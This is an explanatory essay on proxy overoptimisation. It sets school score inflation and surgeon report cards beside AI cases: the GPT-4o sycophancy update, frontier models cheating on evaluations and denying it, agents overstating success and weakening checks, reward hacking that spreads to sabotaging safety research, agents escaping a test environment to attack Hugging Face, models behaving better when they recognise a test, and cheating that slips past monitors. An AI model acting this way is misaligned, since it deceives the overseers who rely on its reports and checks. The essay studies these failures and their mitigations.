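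In the early 1990s, Kentucky introduced its own test and held schools accountable for the results. Education Week (2008) reports that between 1992 and 1994, fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on the state test but slipped slightly on NAEP, a national test. Daniel Koretz, a testing expert at Harvard, told the paper that NAEP showed the state gains were "bogus". In Texas in the 1990s, minority pupils made large gains on the state test and much smaller ones on NAEP.

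In an interview with Education Week, Koretz compared a test to an opinion poll. A test samples a small part of what pupils should know, which works well as long as nobody treats the sampled material differently from the rest. Once the results have consequences, teachers have a reason to concentrate on that material. Scores then rise faster than knowledge, even if every question on the test is good.

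In an invented example, a course has ten equally important topics, the test always covers the same four, and pupils start out knowing half of each topic. If teachers raise knowledge of the tested topics to 80 per cent while knowledge of the others falls to 40, the test score rises from 50 to 80 and knowledge of the whole course rises from 50 to 56. If knowledge of the untested topics falls to 25 per cent, the score still rises to 80, but knowledge of the whole course falls to 47. An inflated score can therefore accompany either a rise or a fall in knowledge of the course, and researchers need a second test to tell which occurred.

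The Kentucky reading results best fit the first of the three claims about proxies. The score stopped tracking reading ability, but a small drop on NAEP is weak evidence that children read worse. In Texas, the smaller gains on NAEP suggest that some of the improvement was real.

Some of the divergence may have causes other than pressure on schools. *Dan Koretz's Big Con*, published in Nonpartisan Education Review, accepts that score inflation is common but disputes Koretz's claim that high stakes cause it. Reardon, Ho and Min (2026), who compare trends on state tests and NAEP, point out that the two also differ in which pupils they cover. They add that theories of score inflation predict that the trends will differ most in the first years of a new testing programme. The standard account of overoptimisation, by contrast, treats the early gains as real.

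Teachers can also raise scores without teaching anything. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) searched Chicago public school records for classrooms where scores jumped unexpectedly and pupils had suspiciously similar answer patterns. They estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4 to 5 per cent of elementary classrooms each year. In 2002 the school system let them design a retest, described in Education Next's *To Catch a Cheat*. The results supported their method, which could distinguish cheating from excellent teaching.

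Altering a pupil's answer sheet resembles a programming agent editing its tests. It makes the score meaningless without directly reducing what the pupil knows, though a struggling child with a false high score may miss out on help. Cheating also cannot account for most of Chicago's improvement. An earlier version of the analysis, reported by The Chicago Reporter, found cheating in about 2 per cent of classrooms between 1993 and 1999 and attributed at most 10 per cent of the city's gains to it.

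### Report cards for heart surgeons

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing the death rates of coronary bypass patients by hospital and surgeon. They wanted to help patients choose and to give hospitals a reason to improve. But a surgeon can also lower their death rate by refusing the patients most likely to die. The states adjusted the rates for how ill patients were, but surgeons could often see risks that the adjustment missed.

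In another invented example, a hospital's published death rate after surgery falls while the expected number of deaths among its patients rises. The hospital sees 80 patients with moderate heart disease, 2 per cent of whom would die after surgery, and 20 with severe disease, 15 per cent of whom would die after surgery and 25 per cent without it. If surgeons operate on everyone, they can expect 4.6 deaths, a death rate of 4.6 per cent. If they refuse the severe cases, the death rate after surgery drops to 2 per cent, but expected deaths among all 100 patients rise to 6.6.

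Detecting whether hospitals select their patients requires data on people who might have had surgery as well as those who did. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) used national records of such patients from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, and found that hospitals in the two states did select. According to a summary from the University of Bristol, severely ill patients received fewer bypass operations and more of the less effective treatments that the report cards didn't cover.

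The report cards also improved how patients were matched to hospitals. But on balance, Dranove and colleagues found that the states used more medical resources and had worse health outcomes, particularly for sicker patients. They conclude that the report cards reduced patients' welfare "at least in the short run", though hospitals might have improved later. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012), a review of further research, reports both patient selection and improvements in quality when results are public.

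This evidence is stronger than the evidence from schools because the real outcome was worse with report cards than without them. It supports the third claim, that people can end up worse off than if nobody had used the measure. However, it doesn't show a peak. The study compared outcomes only with and without report cards, not at several levels of pressure, so it can't establish whether a milder scheme would have helped.

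### How far people resemble a training process

Teachers and surgeons faced the trade-off that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe. Teachers who spent more time on tested topics had less for other topics, and surgeons' report cards omitted the patients they turned away. Neither result requires bad intentions. A teacher may sincerely believe the tested topics matter most, just as a model can exploit a proxy without having reward as its goal.

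Most of Chicago's teachers apparently didn't cheat, even though cheating would have raised their students' scores. Conscience, professional standards and fear of being caught hold people back, whereas a training algorithm has only the restraints that developers build into it, such as a KL penalty. It is therefore risky to infer from an institution's mild failure that a model trained on a similar proxy would also fail mildly.

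Researchers also can't adjust the pressure on a school system in small steps, as they can with a KL penalty. Jacob and Levitt come closest to measuring the response to pressure. They found that cheating increased strongly after fairly minor changes in incentives, and they warn particularly about rules with a sharp cut-off. For example, Chicago put schools with low scores on probation, so a few points could matter a lot to a school near the cut-off.

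These cases lack the early improvement seen with summaries, perhaps because people can find an exploit by reasoning. A surgeon who reads the rules for a report card can see at once that refusing a dangerous case will improve their score, and act on that with the next patient. Policy-gradient training can reinforce an exploit only after the model produces it by chance, and until then the easiest way to raise the proxy may be to do the task better.

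## Observations of AI models in training and public use

An AI company can adjust optimisation pressure much more finely than a school system can, but it seldom publishes the results at each level. It also has no independent measure of whether millions of conversations went well. Observations of real models therefore mostly show that a score differed from what people wanted, and only occasionally show how that difference changed during training.

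### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to the company's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

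OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. One ChatGPT update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed the model's memory of users and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

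An invented example shows how changing the weights of two reward signals can favour flattery. Suppose a frank reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 90 per cent of the weight, the frank reply wins by 0.77 to 0.63. If it has 60 per cent, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.68, although neither signal has become less accurate.

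Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which OpenAI had no pre-release test for. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the model. The user trial had measured thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, which were closely related to the signal OpenAI had just added to training. The trial was therefore unlikely to expose a fault that users enjoyed, much as the raters in the robot-hand experiment could not expose their own mistake.

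By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's user forum, quotes the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

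OpenAI published no separate measurement of true reward, so the evidence that quality fell is the company's own judgement after watching the model in use for two days. That judgement is credible because OpenAI had a commercial reason to keep a version that users rated highly. But OpenAI changed the proxy between the two versions, so the episode doesn't show the effect of optimising the same proxy further, as Gao's curves do. The new version was also worse than a predecessor that OpenAI had already optimised heavily, so the episode doesn't show how either would compare with a model that had no reinforcement learning.

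*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a case from a year later, in which OpenAI built a reward model to encourage a "nerdy" personality. The reward model happened to score outputs that mentioned goblins and similar creatures above comparable outputs that didn't. Models trained on it learned to mention them, OpenAI used some of those outputs to train further models, and several versions of ChatGPT kept bringing up goblins. A trivial error in the reward had conspicuously changed the models' behaviour with little apparent harm, which the uniform bound allows.

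### How often models cheat in tests

Cheating is easier to count than flattery. METR, which tests frontier models, reported in June 2025 that recent models were exploiting flaws in its evaluation tasks. It also varied the instructions to see whether the models would stop. Rogero reproduces the results.

| Instruction | Attempts with cheating |
|---|---|
| Original wording | 80% |
| A request to stick to the approach the designer probably had in mind | 95% |
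| A request not to cheat | 80% |
| A request not to "reward hack" | 70% |
| An appeal to avoid shortcuts because the work will support Alzheimer's research | 70% |

Every figure is a multiple of five, which is consistent with 20 attempts per instruction. With so few attempts, the differences between rows could be chance, but the high rate in all of them could not. The figures show a gap between the score and the intended task, but not whether the models had been more honest earlier in training.

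*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions, for a total of 1,518 runs, and separately audited each run for cheating. Under the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1 per cent without cheating. The pass rate is the proxy and the audited rate is close to a true reward, so the proxy overstated performance by more than half on average, and fivefold for some models. The study did not vary the amount of training, so it does not show whether more optimisation widens the gap between the two rates.

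The UK's AI Security Institute reached a similar conclusion with fewer models, testing five on cybersecurity tasks. Most of them would not admit to cheating when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

Results conflict on whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero cites a report by the coding company Cursor in which more capable models generally cheated more, except for OpenAI's. The ImpossibleBench benchmark showed the same pattern, except for Anthropic's models, but on SpecBench more capable models generally cheated less. Differences between the tasks probably explain some of this conflict, since a model that behaves well on a standard task may cheat on a harder version. More capable models also usually differ in their training data, safety training and grader, so even a consistent trend would not isolate the effect of optimisation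 pressure.

Misconduct also occurs outside tests. Rogero reports that the research organisation Transluce examined transcripts of people working with coding agents and found high rates of agents overstating their success and weakening the checks on their work. Nearly 2 per cent of the transcripts contained a flagrant or highly consequential case.

### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. They used reinforcement learning to train a model only on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating, and in the main runs they chose tasks that were hard to solve honestly. At several points in training, they tested the model on unrelated tasks, from simple chat questions to longer work as an agent.

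According to Rogero's summary of the results, learning to cheat sharply increased the model's deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research. When asked to help with code for safety research, the model tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. Further training on human feedback removed the bad behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks.

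This observation comes closer than any other of a large commercial model to measuring harm separately while optimisation continues. The harm was in behaviour that the reward did not score at all, which is a different failure from writing worse programs. The researchers also chose tasks because they were flawed, so 12 per cent is not an estimate for ordinary training, where most tasks are harder to cheat on.

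In a far more serious case in July 2026, which involved no such selection, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to find answers to the tests they were taking. According to Rogero, OpenAI's models had already been exploiting one of OpenAI's internal systems for more than two months. OpenAI discovered this only when the system crashed. It closed the gaps it knew about and continued training, and within days the models had found another way in. Rogero argues that training during this period rewarded the intrusions. That is plausible, but we can't tell from the sequence of events how much was due to the reward and how much to greater capability.

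### Growing sensitivity to the grader

If a grader rewards exactly what developers want, a model that cares about the task and a model that cares about the grade behave identically. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., July 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes a way to tell the two models apart.

Researchers took saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run that aimed only at capability and included no safety training. They trained two versions of each copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one set, the automatic grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other set, these preferences are reversed. Any difference in behaviour between the two versions shows whether the model follows what the grader rewards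 or what the leadership prefers.

The researchers trained these beliefs into the models instead of stating them in the prompt, because models tended to treat a stated preference as a test. They set the grader's preference against another authority's because, in early trials, a model told about one party's preference inferred that the others shared it. They checked the method on models deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it identified the right party each time.

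In the main example, a model has promised its supervisor to be honest but can finish the task only by breaking the promise.

| Point in training | Promise broken if the grader rewards completion | Promise broken if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewards completion roughly doubled a model's odds of breaking a promise at the early point in training and multiplied them by 68 at the late point. The rise was smaller and less uniform across 14 coding evaluations in which the parties disagreed about style, such as quotation marks. On average, the models sided with the grader more often as training went on, while their choices between other authorities changed little.

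The grader's supposed preferences had a greater effect on behaviour, but reasoning about the grader did not become noticeably more common. On the tests designed to elicit such reasoning, it appeared explicitly in 30 to 32 per cent of each copy's transcripts.

The right-hand column of the table shows that further training did not only make the model's conduct worse. When the late model believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it broke its promise less often than the early model did. Further training had made its conduct depend more on what it believed the grader rewarded, so a mistake in the reward could do more harm. Højmark and colleagues didn't track a true reward through ordinary training, so they found neither a peak nor a fall in it. They also studied only one training run, and the late model broke its promise at close to the table's 87 per cent rate even with no invented documents.

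These results are relevant to Turner's argument that trained models do not normally pursue reward. At least in this run, the model moved towards following the grader. The method cannot distinguish a model that pursues approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to protect some other goal.

### Low cheating rates in the newest models

Five months later, on 6 December, Cawley (2026) reported in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan. The tracker measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато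 менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), gives further results from the same test.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

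Gray Swan's definition of cheating is broad and includes behaviour that doesn't depend on a flaw in a scoring program. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up storage space. It deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting it.

"Far less" in these reports is a comparison with other companies' models, not with earlier ones, though there is also some evidence of a decrease over time. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra on more than 54,000 simulated internal coding tasks and counted about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

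The two findings are compatible. Højmark's team examined unreleased copies of an older model before any safety training, while Gray Swan tested finished products, and the two teams measured different things. A model that follows its grader closely will seldom cheat if it predicts that the grader will catch and penalise cheating, so a single model could score high on Højmark's measure and low on Gray Swan's.

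An informal experiment suggests that recognising a test can change how a model behaves. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) placed Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a sentence identifying the environment as a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely changed the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which fell from 57 to 53 per cent. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. Still, if a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its rate of cheating on a public benchmark will understate its rate elsewhere. It is unknown whether the models recognised Gray Swan's scenarios as tests.

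Measured cheating rates also vary greatly with the choice of test. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tie in Gray Swan's results, but in peralice's environments Opus cheated roughly 30 per cent of the time and Fable roughly 10 per cent. When the automatic grader marked Fable's runs as cheating, peralice at first took this for grader error, then looked more closely and found that the model had misdescribed its own solutions. A less careful auditor would have recorded an even lower rate for Fable.

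Training can also lower the measured rate of cheating while leaving the behaviour in place. Developers often use a monitor, such as another language model, to flag cheating during training and then penalise it. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, Anthropic's alignment blog, October 2026) points out that this penalty also rewards any cheating the monitor misses. Because the monitor has become part of the proxy, optimisation finds its errors too, and a monitor that works well early in training may fail to detect cheating later.

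Their alternative, GRAFT, lets the model learn from flagged attempts instead of penalising them, but confines that learning to a separate set of parameters, which the developer deletes after training. In their experiments, deleting these parameters could prevent cheating, including kinds that the monitor could not detect, while the model still learned the intended task. Hu and colleagues tested only small models and simple monitors, so it is not yet known whether a frontier model's cheating would stay confined in this way.

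### Competing explanations

In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* (2026), the economist Daron Acemoglu argues that relentlessly optimising imperfect metrics such as user approval, engagement and task completion through reinforcement learning leads to cheating, overconfidence and sycophancy. He compares this with social media companies' pursuit of growth. He also suspects that each round of training on a narrow metric distorts the whole model, because developers adjust one large network for every task instead of building separate systems. He would prefer simpler metrics that are harder to game, and models confined to well-defined areas such as legal work.

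The GPT-4o episode and the goblins fit the first part of this argument well. MacDiarmid's results support the second, since training on flawed programming tasks changed behaviour that had nothing to do with programming. But the Anthropic team also found that the damage spread much less when they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The metric was equally narrow in both cases, so its narrowness can't be the whole cause. Acemoglu himself says the distortion can't be established for certain. His remedy also has a problem, because a simpler metric usually leaves more out, and the score in the boat race was already about as simple as a metric can be.

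Some apparent cheating may be a reasonable reading of ambiguous instructions. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated a test in which OpenAI's Astra had to play chess against a strong program as a measure of "your ability". Astra used a chess engine available on the computer in all 20 games. After Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" as what the model could work out by its own reasoning, Astra used the engine in none of five games. A model trained to use tools might reasonably interpret the original instructions as allowing them. However, Astra's final answers in the first 20 games never mentioned the engine, which is less reassuring.

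Ambiguous instructions cannot explain METR's findings, because the cheating rate was 95 per cent even when the instruction was to use only the intended methods. Kouremetis found that detailed rules, with automatic failure as the penalty, cut cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent across 22 models. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under the stricter wording.

Others blame weak tests. NIST, the American standards agency, warns that developers must design training tasks carefully to stop models from settling on unintended solutions that score highly, and that evaluators increasingly face the same problem. This is a narrower version of Acemoglu's explanation, since a test with a loophole is a flawed proxy, but it implies a smaller change, because developers could repair the tests and keep general-purpose models. According to Rogero, sources generally agree that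 such repairs reduce cheating. They may not end it, because capable agents look for another way to cheat when one is blocked, as the developers of the Qwen models found.

Models may also cheat because they learned from human writing, which contains plenty of cheating. To prevent a model from copying what it read, Højmark and colleagues kept descriptions of AI behaviour out of their invented documents. Their early and late copies of o3 came from the same training run and had learned from the same text before that run began, so imitation cannot explain why the late copy followed the grader more closely. Imitation could still explain where the behaviour started, as the few cheating examples did in Khalifa's puzzle experiment.

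## Experiments that limit optimisation or improve the proxy

Observing released models rarely shows why they cheat, because the models differ in too many ways. Experiments on remedies are a better test of the standard explanation for overoptimisation, which is that optimisation moves the policy towards outputs that the proxy misjudges. If this explanation is right, true reward should fall less when developers keep the policy close to the reference policy, distrust high scores for unfamiliar outputs, or retrain the proxy on the policy's current outputs.

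### Penalising distance

Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty in reinforcement learning experiments. A stronger penalty made the gold score level off sooner, at a smaller KL divergence. But the gold score at any given divergence was the same whatever the penalty, so the penalty acted like early stopping. The penalty did raise the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may depend heavily on their training settings.

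This fits the explanation, since true reward depended on how far the policy had moved. It also means that the penalty achieved nothing that stopping the run would not have achieved. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023), when a single reward model was trained on labels of which a quarter were wrong, only a penalty of 0.2 prevented the decline, and it substantially reduced the final gold score. Karwowski's stopping rule had a similar drawback, and a KL limit does not guarantee any improvement if the proxy's errors have heavy tails.

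To choose a penalty well, a developer needs to know roughly where the peak is. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, give a formula that could predict this before any training. For the exact solution under a KL penalty λ, the gain in true reward equals the covariance, under the reference policy, between true reward and

exp(proxy reward / λ) / (the average of exp(proxy reward / λ)).

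A developer can therefore sample responses from the reference policy, score them with both the proxy and a trusted judge, and calculate the whole curve. In the paper's tests, which used the same reward for optimisation and evaluation, the estimates usually settled within 1,000 responses per prompt. Weak penalties needed more responses, because a few high-scoring ones then dominate the average. This seriously limits the method's ability to predict a decline. If an exploit appears in one in a million responses, 1,000 samples will miss it 99.9 per cent of the time, and the forecast will show true reward rising steadily.

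### A limit based on the correlation

Laidlaw and colleagues derive a different limit from r, the base correlation in their definition of reward hacking. They weight each combination of situation and action by how often the reference policy visits it. With both rewards measured in standard deviations under the reference policy, they prove that

change in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [change in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

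Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, which equals C − 1, where C is the coverage. Huang's team uses half this value. The proof splits the proxy into r times the true reward plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward under the reference policy. However the policy changes, the remainder can add at most √((1 − r²) × χ²) to the proxy reward, so any rise beyond that must come from the true reward.

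Gans's three responses show how the bound behaves. The correlation there is 0.88.

| t | KL (nats) | χ² | Guaranteed change in true reward | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.47 | 0.78 | +0.081 | +0.114 |
| 29 | 0.60 | 0.94 | +0.088 | +0.119 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 2.89 | +0.039 | +0.041 |
| 121 | 1.10 | 4.91 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 200 | 2.30 | 23.0 | −0.201 | −0.188 |

The guarantee ends exactly at the break-even point. The bound is this tight only because there are three responses. With millions of responses, it has to allow for the worst pattern of errors consistent with r, so it will usually be far too cautious. A developer also has to know r, which requires a sample of true rewards. Still, the table shows why chi-squared divergence is a better warning than KL divergence. Between t = 121 and t = 200, KL roughly doubles, while χ² grows almost fivefold as the exploit comes to dominate.

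Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in five environments. Three were the traffic, pandemic and insulin simulators that Pan's team had used, and one was a chatbot with a gold reward model. In the fifth, a robot waters tomatoes, but its proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato looks watered to the robot. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with the traffic and insulin figures in thousands.

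| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy, no limit | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

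Without a limit on optimisation, true reward ended below the reference policy's level in all five environments. This is direct evidence that optimising a proxy can be worse than not optimising at all. Pan's comparison of strong and weak agents could not provide such evidence. However, Laidlaw and colleagues chose environments where they expected hacking.

The insulin results illustrate the difference between the two penalties. A KL penalty on actions compares what the two policies do in the same situation. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time therefore receives only a small penalty, even though the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range over many steps. Penalising changes in visit counts accounts for this drift. The distinction disappears for a chatbot giving a single reply, so its two columns differ only in the type of divergence.

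The amount of true reward given up varied widely between environments. The chi-squared penalty on visits achieved 84 per cent of the gain over the reference policy that training on the true reward achieved in traffic, and 86 per cent with insulin. In the pandemic simulator it achieved only 11 per cent, presumably because good policies there look little like the reference. These figures are best cases, because the table gives results for whichever strength of each penalty produced the highest true reward. A developer who could measure the true reward to choose that strength would have little need for a proxy.

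### Sampling from the top fraction

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a cruder cap called a quantilizer, which ranks the reference policy's possible actions by proxy reward and picks at random from the top fraction q. The selection model in the section on probability theory is effectively a quantilizer. MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), illustrates the problem quantilizers are meant to address with a system whose goal is to win money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash.

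With q = 0.01, a quantilizer makes no action more than 100 times as likely as it is under the reference policy, so expected harm can grow at most a hundredfold. If the reference policy would cause a crash one time in a million, the quantilizer will do so at most one time in 10,000. This bound holds however wrong the proxy is about crashes.

Quantilization depends on harmful actions being much rarer than q. In Gans's example, the exploit makes up 2 per cent of the reference policy's output. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 picks it 4 per cent of the time and earns an average true reward of 0.88, which is higher than the peak true reward under a KL penalty. With q = 0.01, every output in the top fraction is an exploit, and the average true reward is 0.40.

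Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's guarantee as a minimum on average true reward:

average proxy reward − k/q,

where k is the average amount by which the proxy overrates the reference policy's actions. This version assumes that the proxy never underrates anything. (Carey extends it to limited underrating.) Otherwise large errors in opposite directions could cancel out in k, and selection would keep the overrated actions and discard the underrated ones.

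Carey also tried quantilizers on three games, using human play as the reference policy. In each game, an agent trained only on the proxy gamed it and got a low true reward, and the quantilizers did better than that agent. Compared with plain imitation, q = 0.01 did substantially better for a simulated hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two games. One of those was pinball, the only game to which the guarantee applied. A lack of data may be part of the reason, since the top 1 per cent of 380 pinball games is about four games, compared with 38 for the hopping robot.

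### Reward models that disagree

An ensemble is a set of reward models trained on the same task from different random starting points. The models mostly agree on familiar outputs. If they disagree about an unfamiliar output, a high score from any of them is less reliable.

Suppose five models each give a sound response a score of 2. One model scores an exploit at 5, and the other four score it at 1.5. The exploit wins if the system uses the average score, by 2.2 to 2. It loses if the system uses the lowest score, or if it subtracts half the variance from the average, which leaves the exploit with 1.22. If all five models score the exploit at 2.5, it wins under all three rules.

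Coste and colleagues tested the three rules with five proxies of 44 million parameters each and a gold model of 7 billion. Under best-of-n sampling, with n up to 12,500, gold scores did not decline with the lowest-score rule or the variance rule, even when a quarter of the labels were wrong. They did decline with plain averaging when the labels were that noisy. Final gold scores were up to about 30 per cent higher than with single reward models when the labels were clean, and up to about 75 per cent higher when they were noisy. Part of this advantage comes from avoiding a decline, because the single models had already passed their peaks by the end of the run.

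In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger. This is good evidence that being cautious about the proxy and limiting how far the policy moves from its starting point address the same problem.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion using comparisons made by people. They built two kinds of ensemble. In one, the five models shared a pretrained network and differed only in the final training on comparisons. In the other, which took more compute, each model was pretrained separately from scratch. Separate pretraining matters because reward models with almost identical test accuracy could still behave differently under optimisation. Two separately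 pretrained models picked a different best response out of 16 more than half the time.

In best-of-n summarisation, a larger reward model judged the policy's outputs against those of the reference policy. The policy's win rate was 85.3 per cent with a single reward model, 87.3 per cent with an ensemble that needed less compute and 90 per cent with one that needed more. The reinforcement learning experiments used separate policies trained under KL penalties of different strengths. Weaker penalties let a policy move further from the reference policy and earn more proxy reward, but the larger reward model sometimes gave such policies lower scores. This happened most with single models and least with the ensembles that needed more compute. A separate language model, which had not been trained on the comparison data, showed more declines than the larger reward model, so a judge trained on the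 same comparisons as the proxy can miss some declines.

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for response patterns that every member of an ensemble rewarded. About 8 per cent of the assistant responses in the comparison data were lists, and people preferred lists no more often than they rejected them. After training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's responses were lists. Training against one ensemble doubled the length of summaries. Training against another, which rewarded factual accuracy, made summaries shorter and led the policy to leave out numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims has fewer possible errors.

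A theorem by Monteiro Paes and colleagues explains both sets of results. If reward models are independent draws from some training process, then optimising the average of n of them approaches the result of optimising the process's average model, and the difference shrinks like 1/√n. As n grows, the models' independent errors average out, but the errors they share remain. Convergence can also require a very large n. For rewards between −1 and 1 and λ = 0.1, the constant in their worst-case bound is about five billion.

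### Pessimism with a single reward model

Huang and colleagues apply their chi-squared penalty when the system chooses a response, so it needs neither retraining nor an ensemble. Under a KL penalty, a response's probability grows exponentially with its proxy reward. Under a chi-squared penalty of strength β, the solution is

π(y) = π₀(y) × max(0, proxy reward − c) / β,

where the cut-off c makes the probabilities add up to one. Probability now grows only in a straight line, so an extreme score counts for much less. The system approximates this distribution by drawing many responses and accepting or rejecting them at random with suitable odds.

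In Gans's example, the pessimistic rule with the best choice of β, about 0.072, assigns the exploit 4.5 per cent of the probability and achieves an average true reward of 0.878, compared with peaks of 0.862 under the KL penalty and 0.844 for best-of-n. Huang and colleagues also prove that drawing more samples doesn't cause a decline once β is fixed. On a set of school mathematics problems, best-of-n accuracy rose and then fell as n increased, while the pessimistic rule's accuracy rose and stayed high.

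The rule makes extra computation safe, but the developer still has to decide how far to trust the proxy when choosing β. A large β wastes good information from the proxy, while a small one lets optimisation reduce true reward again. In Gans's example, true reward is back at its starting level when β is about 0.0014, and it is lower still for any smaller β.

### Retraining the proxy on fresh outputs

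Christiano's 2017 team, whose simulated hand only appeared to grasp a ball, also trained some reward models only on comparisons collected at the start, instead of collecting more as the agent learned. The results were poor because the early comparisons captured only part of the true reward. In the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless rallies that repeated the same moves.

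Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning formula to predict how much repeated feedback should help. Suppose a developer splits a total distance d into k equal stages, with a new reward model for each. The gain in gold score then becomes

d(a − b log d + b log k),

which is b × d × log k more than with a single reward model. This assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances add up. On those assumptions, each stage simply repeats the first one's gain. In the earlier illustrative case, with a = 1 and b = 0.4, four stages would raise the peak gain from 1.8 to 7.2. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail beyond some number of stages.

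Collecting new feedback as the policy changes seems to reduce overoptimisation. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of feedback with a 410-million-parameter policy, small proxy reward models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In each round, the gold model labelled pairs of the latest policy's responses to 1,000 prompts. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high divergence. But for most methods the improvements shrank after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained under every design they tried.

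The best results came from pooling all the comparisons so far and restarting the policy from the reference policy each time. Proxies trained only on the latest batch also did far better than in round one with the same amount of data, so the data's freshness must have helped, as the explanation predicts. The pooled results alone can't show this, because by round four the proxy has four times as much data and might have improved just as much with more of the original kind.

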